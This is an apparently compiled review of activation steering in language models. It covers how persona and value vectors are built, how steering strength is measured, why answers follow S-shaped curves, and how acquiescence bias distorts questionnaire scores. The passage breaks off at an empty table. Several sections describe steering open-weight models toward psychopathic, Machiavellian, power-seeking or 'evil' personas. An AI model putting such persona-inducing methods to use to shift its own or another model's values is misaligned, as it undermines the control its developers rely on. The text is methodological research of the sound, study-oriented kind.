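# How language models' choices and questionnaire scores change with the strength of persona and value steering

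## What steering strength is and how answers are scored

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that is associated with a trait, such as agreeableness, and adds it to the activations while the model processes new text. Turner and colleagues introduced the technique in 2023, using a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. Researchers have since built directions for personality traits, values, preferences between tasks, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The method requires access to the activations, so nearly all published experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

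The researcher also chooses how much of the direction to add, and can plot how the model's answers change with that amount, like a dose-response curve for a drug. Suppose a model reads the statement "I like to see the best in others" and must pick one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (1 point) to "strongly agree" (5 points). Without steering, it picks "agree" and scores 4. With a little of an agreeableness vector added, it still picks "agree", but "strongly agree" becomes more probable. With more, it switches to "strongly agree" and scores 5. Adding even more cannot raise the score, because 5 is the maximum, and at some strength the model stops writing sensible text. The unit of strength and the method of turning answers into numbers both affect how steep the curve looks and where it seems to bend.

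### The addition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers in turn computes a result from this vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

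Steering changes the residual stream partway up the stack. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. At $\alpha = 0$ the model runs as usual, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it toward the opposite of the trait. Later layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so the push travels upward along with everything the model has computed from the text.

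### Where the vector comes from

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They start from questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. In one of their items, developers propose to make the model speak in more slang, and the model either consents to the change or refuses. Each question yields two prompts, identical except that one ends in the letter of the target answer and the other ends in the other letter. The researchers run both through the model, record the residual stream at the answer letter, subtract, and average over all questions:

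$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $x_i$ the question, and $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ the two answer letters. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, but not the effect of their different answer letters, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations cluster by letter. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore randomise which letter stands for the target, so that the average is not just a vector for "A". At test time, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Coefficients of −1 and +1 shifted the answers on most of the seven behaviours they tried.

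Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025), are computed from whole responses instead of multiple-choice answers. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) use this method on three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they write five instructions that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite, then ask the model 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the responses, and they keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean of the opposite set from the mean of the trait set to get the vector.

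The arithmetic is nearly the same as in contrastive activation addition, since an average of differences equals a difference of averages when every pair is complete. But contrastive activation addition uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a single letter, which isolates the choice of an answer. The persona recipe uses two sets of written responses, which also differ in vocabulary, tone and length, and the vector includes those differences too. The recipe also works only if the model will act out the trait. When Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any "evil" responses, so there were no activations to average for that trait.

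A vector can also come from a probe, a small linear model that predicts some quantity from the activations. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters. They collected activations while the model answered other questions in keeping with each character's description, and fitted

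$$s = w^{\top}a + b$$

where $s$ is the trait score and $a$ the activation. The weight vector $w$ then serves as the steering vector. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, do the same with a different target: they fit the probe to utilities, numbers that summarise how readily the model picks each task over others.

Probe weights and mean differences can point in different directions. A mean difference runs from the average activation of one group to that of the other, whereas a regression finds the direction that best predicts the score, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. Their lengths also scale differently. If every activation in a model were twice as large, the mean difference would double but the probe weight would halve, because it is measured in trait points per unit of activation.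 So a coefficient of 1 on a raw probe vector doesn't correspond to any obvious amount of steering.

A vector's steering effect depends on the contrast used to build it. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) uses the statement about seeing the best in others to build an agreeableness vector in two ways. In one, the prompt asks the model whether the statement fits, and the researchers record activations on a prefilled "Yes" or "No". In the other, the statement itself is the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself." Probes on the Yes/No activations separated a trait from its opposite perfectly in every model and layer checked, while probes on the full statements did so in 0.60% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute the perfect separation to the meaning of "Yes" and "No" themselves, and for that reason built their probe vectors only from the Yes/No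 activations. However, when they built mean-difference vectors, those from the full statements had the strongest effect on free answers far more often than those from "Yes" and "No".

### Units of dose

Papers report the coefficient in at least three units. Some multiply the raw vector by it: Wu and Henriksson use a fixed ±2, Zeng and colleagues use 0 to 2.5, and Tan and colleagues use −1.5 to 1.5. Gilg and colleagues express the push as a fraction of the typical length, or norm, of the residual stream at the layer where they add it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does the same, using the average norm over a large set of real chat conversations. Blas and colleagues introduce a third unit, the centroid unit. One centroid unit is half the distance between two centroids, which are the mean activation of texts that express the trait and the mean activation of texts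 that express its opposite.

We can convert between units of steering strength using a few lengths. If the residual stream at some layer has an average norm of 100 and the steering vector is a mean difference of length 5, a coefficient of 2 adds a push of length 10, which is 10% of the norm. The two centroids are 5 apart and one centroid unit is half that distance, or 2.5, so the push is 4 centroid units.

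| Unit | Length added at a coefficient of 1 | Coefficient for a push of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of the raw vector | 5 | 2 |
| Fraction of the residual-stream norm | 100 | 0.10 |
| Centroid units | 2.5 | 4 |
| Vector rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the coefficient is still 2 and the vector is still 5 long, but the model's residual stream has a norm of 400, the push falls to 2.5% of the norm. A similar difference may explain a result from Wu and Henriksson, who used a coefficient of 2 in all three of their models to steer short written answers to school questions. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, steering toward the traits changed the average score by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and by 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. The larger model may resist steering better, or it may have received a smaller push relative to its activations, and the raw coefficient isn't enough to tell which.

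Each unit of steering strength has a limitation. A raw vector is long when the model's trait and non-trait responses differ sharply, so the same coefficient can produce quite different pushes for two traits in the same model. The norm fraction removes this problem and makes it easy to build a matched random vector (a control of equal length in an arbitrary direction), but it doesn't reflect how far the trait normally moves the activations. Centroid units do. Blas and colleagues argue for them mainly on practical grounds, because with steps of length 1 the best setting at some layers could be 10,000 or more steps away, too far for an ordinary search to reach. But an activation rarely starts at the midpoint between the centroids, so adding one unit does not make it typical of the trait.

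The effect of steering also depends on the layer where the vector is added. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-27B worked in layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23, although their probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a preference was not the best one for steering. Frising and Balcells add their vector at every layer. The residual stream carries each addition into later layers, where the additions accumulate, so their working limit of 0.4 does not convert simply to a strength for steering at one layer.

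Researchers also add the vector at different tokens. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token before the answer, though they otherwise follow contrastive activation addition, while Lu and colleagues add it at every token. Blas and colleagues compared adding it at every token of the response with adding it at every second, third or fourth token. In written answers, steering had the strongest effect at every token, followed by every second token. They saw no such pattern in questionnaire answers, which is unsurprising since those answers are one token long.

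Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B at 10% of the norm in two experiments. A judge model passed about 90% of the responses as coherent when they steered only the tokens that describe the tasks, but failed 97% when they steered all tokens. The experiments also differ in their prompts and by two layers, but a gap of that size makes it hard to treat "10% of the norm" as one dose. In their main experiment, they added the vector to one task and subtracted it from the other, so a reported coefficient of 0.06 puts the two tasks 0.12 apart.

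The same coefficient in two papers therefore does not mean the same steering strength. A usable report of steering strength gives the length of the vector, the norm of the residual stream, and the layer and tokens steered. Even these details specify only the size of the change to the activations, not how strongly a given model responds to it.

### Types of item

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test. The simplest is the two-option choice item, such as the one about slang. Panickssery and colleagues score it by the probability the model gives to the target answer, averaged over 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. Tan and colleagues prefer the logit difference,

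$$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$$

which equals the log-odds of the target answer against the other. Both measures rank answers in the same order, but they stretch the scale differently. A logit difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 to about 88%, and a difference of 4 to about 98%. Two equal steps in log-odds thus look like a large gain followed by a small one in probability. Tan and colleagues chose log-odds because they expected it to follow the activations more nearly in a straight line, and they summarise each curve by its steerability slope, the slope of a line fitted to log-odds against the coefficient.

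Personality questionnaires use Likert items, which are statements rated on a scale of agreement. To score a trait, researchers reverse the answers to its reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait, and then average over all its items. For example, "I feel little concern for others" is a reverse-keyed item for agreeableness. Frising and Balcells report that Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with it when playing Tony Soprano and strongly agreed when playing Logan Roy, the patriarch of the series *Succession*. On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces each answer $r$ to a reverse-keyed item with $6 - r$, so Soprano's 2 becomes a 4 for agreeableness and Roy's 5 becomes a 1.

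Reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score, help distinguish a change in the trait from a general tendency to say yes. If a vector raises agreement with every statement by one point, the score on a questionnaire worded entirely in the direction of the trait also rises by one point, and the steering appears to work. If half of the items are reverse-keyed, the gains and losses cancel and the score does not change. This matters in practice for vectors built from Yes/No answers, since Tan and colleagues found that many of their vectors steer more easily toward "Yes" than toward "No". Balancing the items corrects only the average, however. A vector that both changes the trait and increases agreement will show a steep curve on one half of the items and a shallow or falling curve on the other, so it helps to look at the halves separately.

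In a pairwise choice, the model picks one of two options. Gilg and colleagues offer it two tasks and let it carry out the one it prefers. They present each pair in both orders to remove any preference for whichever task comes first. They report how often the model chose the steered task, counting only trials in which it made a choice. This rate excludes refusals, so a rise in them would not show in the curve. They therefore plot the refusal rate beside it.

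Situational tests present a short scenario and ask for a free answer, which a person or program must then rate. In one example from Blas and colleagues, the model must write what it would do if it came across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. For their sweeps over coefficients, Blas and colleagues rated answers with a classifier that takes little compute, trained on the same statements they had used to build the steering vectors. It rates answers without the scenario as input and gives higher scores to those that sound like the training statements, which is roughly how the vector makes answers sound. They acknowledge this bias and had GPT-5.1 rate the answers again, with the scenario included, before comparing methods. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, although it was also one of the two models they steered. They checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits, using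 responses from a third model, and got curves of similar shape.

### Reading probabilities and sampling answers

A researcher can score a choice or Likert item by computing the probabilities of the permitted answers from the logits, or by letting the model answer and recording what it picks. The two methods can give different curves against steering strength, even from the same activations.

On the same five-point item, an unsteered model might give the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2%, 5%, 18%, 45% and 30%. The expected score, which weights each answer by its probability, is 3.96. If slight steering changes the probabilities to 1%, 4%, 14%, 40% and 41%, the expected score rises to 4.16. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable answer, the score jumps from 4 to 5. Further steering that raises the probability of "strongly agree" to 60% increases the expected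 score again, but the greedy score stays at 5. Frising and Balcells saw such jumps when they asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose five self-descriptions out of ten. As the coefficient rose, the selection changed in unevenly spaced steps.

Averaging over many items hides the jumps in individual answers. The 120-item inventory of Blas and colleagues has 24 items for each of its five traits, so a one-point change in one answer moves the trait score by about 0.04. The resulting smooth line shows how many items have crossed their thresholds, but little about how any single item responds.

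Sampling, in which the model draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, gives a noisy estimate of those probabilities that improves with more samples. If a model picks the steered task half the time, 20 independent trials estimate that share with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 600 trials, the number behind each point in the main experiment of Gilg and colleagues, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Reading the logits avoids this noise but can hide a breakdown, because the log-odds between "A" and "B" can be computed even when the model is about to write something else entirely. Forcing the model to choose from a fixed set of answers can also hide a breakdown. Blas and colleagues allow only the letters A to E on the questionnaire, so every answer is valid, and they have to judge from the written situational answers whether the model is still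 fluent.

### Shapes of the curve

Most of the curves in this literature have one of four shapes. On a linear curve, equal increases in the coefficient add equal amounts to the score. An S-shaped curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. A saturating curve also levels off, but without the slow start. An inverted U rises to a peak and then falls.

All four appear in the experiments or in the theory behind them. Blas and colleagues report nearly linear curves for situational tests, but they measured only up to the coefficient with the strongest effect, so they could not have seen a decline beyond it. Gilg and colleagues find that positive steering adds little on harmless tasks, and they suspect saturation, since the model already rates most such tasks highly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes an inverted U over coefficients from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait peaks at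 low to moderate strength and then declines, while coherence and relevance fall throughout.

The shape can also depend on which words the researcher counts. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the combined probability of all the words in the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most single words rises and then falls as a few words take up most of the probability. A researcher could therefore report a reversal if they track one word for "agree" and a plateau if they track all such words.

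Comparing only the two ends of a curve is even riskier. Zeng and colleagues classify a trait partly by how much its score changes from a coefficient of 0 to 2.5, and a trait with a low starting score must gain about 10 points out of 100 to count as steerable. If a trait rose from 20 to 60 at a coefficient of 1.5 and fell back to 25 at 2.5, its gain would be 5 points, and they would classify it as "intractable".

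## Why a steady push gives an S-shaped change in answers

If each extra unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds between two answers, the probability of the target answer must follow an S-shaped curve, because a probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The model's internal response can therefore be linear throughout, with the bend appearing only because the researcher measures the answer as a probability.

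### From activations to log-odds

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at one layer. The layers above are nonlinear, but they respond almost linearly to a small enough push, so doubling the push roughly doubles the change at the last layer. Let $h_L$ be the unsteered residual stream at the last layer and $J$ the matrix that describes how the upper layers pass on a small change. The steered stream at the last layer is then about $h_L + \alpha Jv$.

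The model computes an answer's logit by multiplying this stream by the answer's own weight vector, $u_{+}$ for the target answer and $u_{-}$ for the other. (A rescaling step comes just before, and the approximation treats it as constant.) The log-odds are the difference between the two logits:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (u_{+}-u_{-})^{\top}h_L + \alpha\,(u_{+}-u_{-})^{\top}Jv = a + b\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the item's log-odds without steering and $b$ is its steerability slope. Solving for the probability gives

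$$p = \sigma(a + b\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\alpha)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the standard S-curve. This $p$ is the target's share of the probability that the two answers have between them.

The slope $b$ depends on how much of the push reaches the final layer in the direction that separates the two answers. A vector can therefore separate a trait from its opposite very well inside the model and still have a slope near zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a cruder version of the same approximation, skipping the layers in between and multiplying the steering vector directly by the output weights. If the result favours the target word, steering should make that word more likely. For some concepts the result did not favour the target word, and steering had no effect even though the concepts were present in the activations.

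Psychologists have long used the same curve to describe test questions. In item response theory, which models each answer separately, the two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a correct answer as $\sigma(\text{discrimination} \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))$. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this model to language models' answers on benchmark questions. For a steered item, the coefficient takes the place of ability, $b$ is the discrimination, and $-a/b$ is the difficulty, which here is the coefficient at which the two answers are equally likely.

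### Where an item starts

As an illustration with invented numbers, take an item with $a = -2$ and $b = 1$.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of the target answer | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The log-odds rise by 1 at every step, while the probability rises by 0.15, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.15. At any point on the curve, the probability changes at the rate

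$$\frac{dp}{d\alpha} = b\,p\,(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $b/4$. At 2% or 98% it is about a thirteenth of that. A push that adds 1 to the log-odds takes an item from 50% to 73%, but another from only 2% to 5%, and a third from 98% to 99.3%. The vector is equally strong in all three cases.

In an experiment in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), steering had a large effect on the logit difference but changed few verdicts. The researchers steered along a direction that separates "Yes" from "No" verdicts, and each unit of strength raised the logit difference by 2.39. Going from a strength of −1 to +1 therefore added about 4.8, enough to raise the probability of "Yes" from 8% to 92% on an item that is undecided without steering. The share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. If every item had the same slope,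 only items that started within 2.39 of zero would change their verdict, so about nine in ten must have started further from zero. Matched random directions changed the logit difference by only about 0.0001 per unit, so the size of the push does not explain the 2.39 rise.

Starting probabilities near 0 or 1 are also hard to measure. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with the user. Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of statements on topics where it would endorse either side, such as cats versus dogs, and with 96% of correct statements of settled fact, such as that the Earth is round. At a steering coefficient of 2, agreement fell by 89% on the first group and by 14% on the second. Buchan concludes that the difference cannot come from the starting levels, which were about the same.

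The factual items may have smaller slopes, or they may have started much further from the midpoint of the logistic curve than the sampled percentages can show. Buchan estimated agreement from 20 sampled answers per item, and a model that says "yes" all 20 times may have log-odds of 4 or of 10. A push of −5 would reverse the answer to an item at 4 but leave an item at 10 above 99% agreement. Reading the logits would distinguish the two explanations. Buchan similarly notes that the measure that best predicted the size of the effect may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is.

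### Averages over items

Researchers usually plot the average over many items, and averaging can remove the S shape. The next example has three items that all have a slope of 1 but start at different log-odds.

| Item | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = -4$ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| $a = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $a = 4$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

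The average rises almost linearly, by 0.17 and then by 0.16, but none of the individual items does. The middle item changes mostly in the first half of the range, the lowest changes mostly in the second half, and the highest hardly changes. The average eventually flattens, reaching 0.96 at a coefficient of 6, but a researcher who stopped at 4 would report a linear response.

Averaging probabilities across items also makes the response to steering look weaker. If we convert the averages back into log-odds, they rise by about 0.4 per unit of steering, although every item rises by 1. Averaging the items' log-odds instead gives a slope of exactly 1. So a shallow curve of average probabilities may mean that the vector is weak, or that the items' log-odds differ widely before steering.

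Differences in starting points also explain the uneven steps that Frising and Balcells saw when Llama 3.3 70B chose five self-descriptions out of ten. Each statement starts with its own log-odds relative to the others, and it enters or leaves the selection once the push is strong enough to offset them. The derivation does not require these changes to happen at evenly spaced push strengths.

### Five-point items

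A five-point item has five answer tokens, and under the same approximation each token's logit changes in a straight line with the coefficient. Suppose that each step up the scale gains one extra unit of logit, so that "strongly agree" gains 5 per unit of steering, "agree" gains 4, and so on down to 1. If $p_k$ is the unsteered probability of answer $k$, the expected score is

$$E(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k\,e^{k\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k\,e^{k\alpha}}$$

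Take the item used earlier, for which an unsteered model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2%, 5%, 18%, 45% and 30%.

| Coefficient | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1.15 | 1.55 | 2.72 | 3.96 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.93 |

The score follows an S-shaped curve between its limits of 1 and 5, and the unsteered model starts on the upper part. Steering up by one unit therefore adds 0.59 points, while steering down by one unit removes 1.24. A researcher who tested only −1 and +1 might conclude that the vector suppresses the trait better than it induces it, even though it shifts the logits by the same amount in both directions.

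The slope of this curve equals the variance of the model's answers, so, as in the two-option case, the score barely moves on an item where the model is certain. The curve assumes that the vector's push increases by the same amount with each step up the scale. A vector might instead raise "agree" more than "strongly agree", and strong enough steering would then lower a model's answer from 5 to 4 without any loss of coherence.

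Psychologists more often use the graded response model, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies to language models' answers on a seven-point scale. For a five-point item, the probabilities of scoring at least 2, at least 3, at least 4 and 5 each follow an S-curve with its own midpoint. The expected score is always 1 plus the sum of these four probabilities, so even a single item's expected score combines four S-curves. When their midpoints lie far apart, the expected score can rise almost in a straight line over much of its range.

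### A push toward agreement

All of this assumes that the push acts on the trait. A vector that only makes the model agree more can produce the same curves, unless reverse-keyed items cancel its effect. If it adds $c$ points to every answer and a share $r$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the questionnaire score changes by

$$\Delta = c\,(1-2r)$$

Suppose a model averages 3.2 on items worded toward the trait and 2.8 on reverse-keyed items, and steering adds 1 point to every answer. If 20% of the items are reverse-keyed, the questionnaire score rises from 3.2 to 3.8, although the trait has not changed.

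Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a way to separate the two effects. If $F$ and $R$ are the average raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, then

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

In the example, $F$ rises from 3.2 to 4.2 and $R$ from 2.8 to 3.8. The trait estimate stays at 3.2, while the agreement estimate rises from 0 to 1. Researchers can plot both estimates against the steering coefficient without extra measurements if the questionnaire has enough items of each kind.

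Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is serious, although they did not steer any models. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open-weight, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with forward-keyed items tended to agree less with reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, these correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a general lean toward one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave the same number for every item.

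Models lean toward agreement in some tests and toward "no" in others. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items, then subtracted their average from the average on forward-keyed items. They found gaps of 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. (This gap is twice the agreement estimate above.) In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five models leaned toward "no" on English questions about legal texts. Rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Most of the models also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means agreement. A vector that changes this lean could therefore raise or lower a trait score, depending on its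 sign and the wording of the items.

Buchan's vector, which was meant to reduce sycophancy, runs from the average activation before agreeing answers to the average before disagreeing ones. On matters of taste, it reduced agreement with one side by 92% and with the opposite side by 75%. It also reduced agreement with correct factual statements, so it suppressed agreement that wasn't sycophantic. If the test had contained only false or flattering statements, the vector would have appeared to work as intended.

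The choice of questionnaire may matter in the same way in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). They steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward risk and scored two questionnaires. On the BFI-44, a Big Five inventory, 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed. DOSPERT, which asks how likely one is to do various risky things, has no reverse-keyed items. Vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game had a median effect of 33 times the spread of random vectors on DOSPERT, against 7 times on the BFI-44. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this difference to DOSPERT asking directly about risk. A general push toward high ratings would also widen the gap, since DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items to cancel it. But not all their vectors can produce such a push, because those built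 from personality descriptions show no such difference between the questionnaires.

Balanced items protect the trait score from a general push toward higher ratings or "Yes" only while answers have room to move. Suppose a model already scores 4.8 on a balanced five-point questionnaire, averaging 4.8 on forward-keyed items and 1.2 on reverse-keyed items. A push that would add 1 point to every answer can raise the forward-keyed average only to 5, but it raises the reverse-keyed average to 2.2, so the trait score falls to 4.4. Yes/No items scored by probability have the same problem. If a model gives the trait answer 2% of the time and a vector adds 4 to the log-odds of "Yes", the probability of the trait answer rises to about 50% on items where that answer is "Yes" and falls to almost zero where it is "No". The average rises from 2% to about 25%, even though the vector does not push toward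 the trait. Averaging log-odds avoids this problem because the gain of 4 on one half of the items cancels the loss of 4 on the other.

### Examples in the prompt

The intercept $a$ also depends on what the model has read before the question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests how the prompt and steering combine by varying both. It uses five sets of 1,000 Yes/No items that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" fits it for the other half.

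Bigelow and colleagues put between 0 and 128 other questions from the same set, each answered in the persona, before the question in the prompt. They also used contrastive activation addition to build a steering vector for the persona, which they added at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 33 coefficients from −10 to 10. For every combination of coefficient and number of answered questions, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly drawn prompts.

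Their theory treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as the persona or that it should not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the persona. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior. In the notation used above, with $N$ for the number of examples, the log-odds are

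$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\delta$ makes each further example count for less than the one before.

The four constants were fitted separately for each combination of model and item set. Each fit left out a few neighbouring steering coefficients and was then used to predict the probabilities at those coefficients. Averaged over the five item sets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. A separate test on Llama-3.1-70B also gave 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim anyway, such as an interest in science.

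These correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because the probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over the grid and any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate highly with them. Most of the omitted coefficients also lie between others that the researchers used for the fit, so the test is mainly of interpolation.

The results support additivity. If examples made the model easier or harder to steer, the slope $b$ would change with $N$, but a single slope for each item set describes the data well from 0 to 128 examples. The Bayesian interpretation is harder to test, because the linear approximation at the start of this section gives the same $a + b\alpha$ without assuming anything about beliefs. Bigelow and colleagues also derive their steering term from a linear assumption, that the model represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

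### Small changes near the midpoint

Additivity means that steering can take the place of examples. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

$$N^{*} = \left[-\frac{a+b\alpha}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

With the invented values $a = -4$, $b = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach the crossover point. It needs 9 at a steering coefficient of 1, 4 at a coefficient of 2, and 1 at a coefficient of 3. Bigelow and colleagues compared predicted crossover points with those they observed and found correlations of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

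Close to the crossover, where the probability curve is steepest, a small change in strength can flip the model's behaviour. Greedy decoding makes the change abrupt because it always picks the more likely option. In the item with $a = -2$ and $b = 1$, raising the strength from 1.9 to 2.1 increases the target's probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%, but the greedy answer switches from the other option to the target. With a steeper slope, sampled answers change abruptly too. The probability goes from 10% to 90% over a range of $4.4/b$, which is 4.4 units of strength when $b$ is 1 and 0.44 units when $b$ is 10.

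The flip to a persona could reinforce itself in a long conversation. The examples in the experiment were written as earlier exchanges between a user and the model, so the model's own persona-like answers should also count as evidence if they stay in the prompt, pushing the next answer further toward the persona. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that behaviour might change suddenly once steering or context passes a threshold.

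### How far the straight line extends

For Llama-3.1-8B, the S-curve fit the answers at steering coefficients from −3 to 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 on the two nihilism sets. Between −1 and 1, the effect of steering was close to linear even when measured as a probability. With much stronger steering, the average probability drifted to 0.5 however many examples the prompt contained, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as a breakdown to chance. But a model that said "Yes" to everything would also average 0.5, because "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of the items.

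Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar limit in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using tests that included psychopathy items and written answers about seeking power. The log-odds rose almost linearly at small coefficients, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving the region that the upper layers can decode. Their formula, a straight line multiplied by a factor that decays with strength, explained 97% of the variance in the psychopathy log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen for a mean-difference vector. But log-odds can follow a regular curve while the answers change very little. In their comparison of steering methods, the same type of vector raised accuracy on the psychopathy items only from 50% to 53% in Gemma and to 55% in Qwen.

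Bigelow and colleagues also note that they tested only one way of building vectors and only concepts with two sides. They also report that steering had a clear effect in only one or a few layers of each model, and no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. They fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts, which it describes better than the raw data. A smooth average curve does not show how many individual items follow it, or whether some move in the opposite direction.

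## Two-option behaviour items: average slopes and items that move the wrong way

The first large tests of steering used two-option behaviour items, where one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Most steering vectors moved the average answer as intended. Later researchers measured the effect on each item separately and found that steering pushed about a third of the items the wrong way, and nearly half for some behaviours.

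### Average probabilities in Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in 2023 and tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions, then rescaled the vectors to a common length, so that a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour. To choose a layer, they steered at each layer with coefficients of −1 and +1. The best layer in the 13B model was usually 14 or 15, slightly later than in the 7B model. The table gives the average probability of the target answer over 50 new questions, with the vector added at layer 13 in both models.

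| Behaviour | 7B, −1 | 7B, 0 | 7B, +1 | 13B, −1 | 13B, 0 | 13B, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
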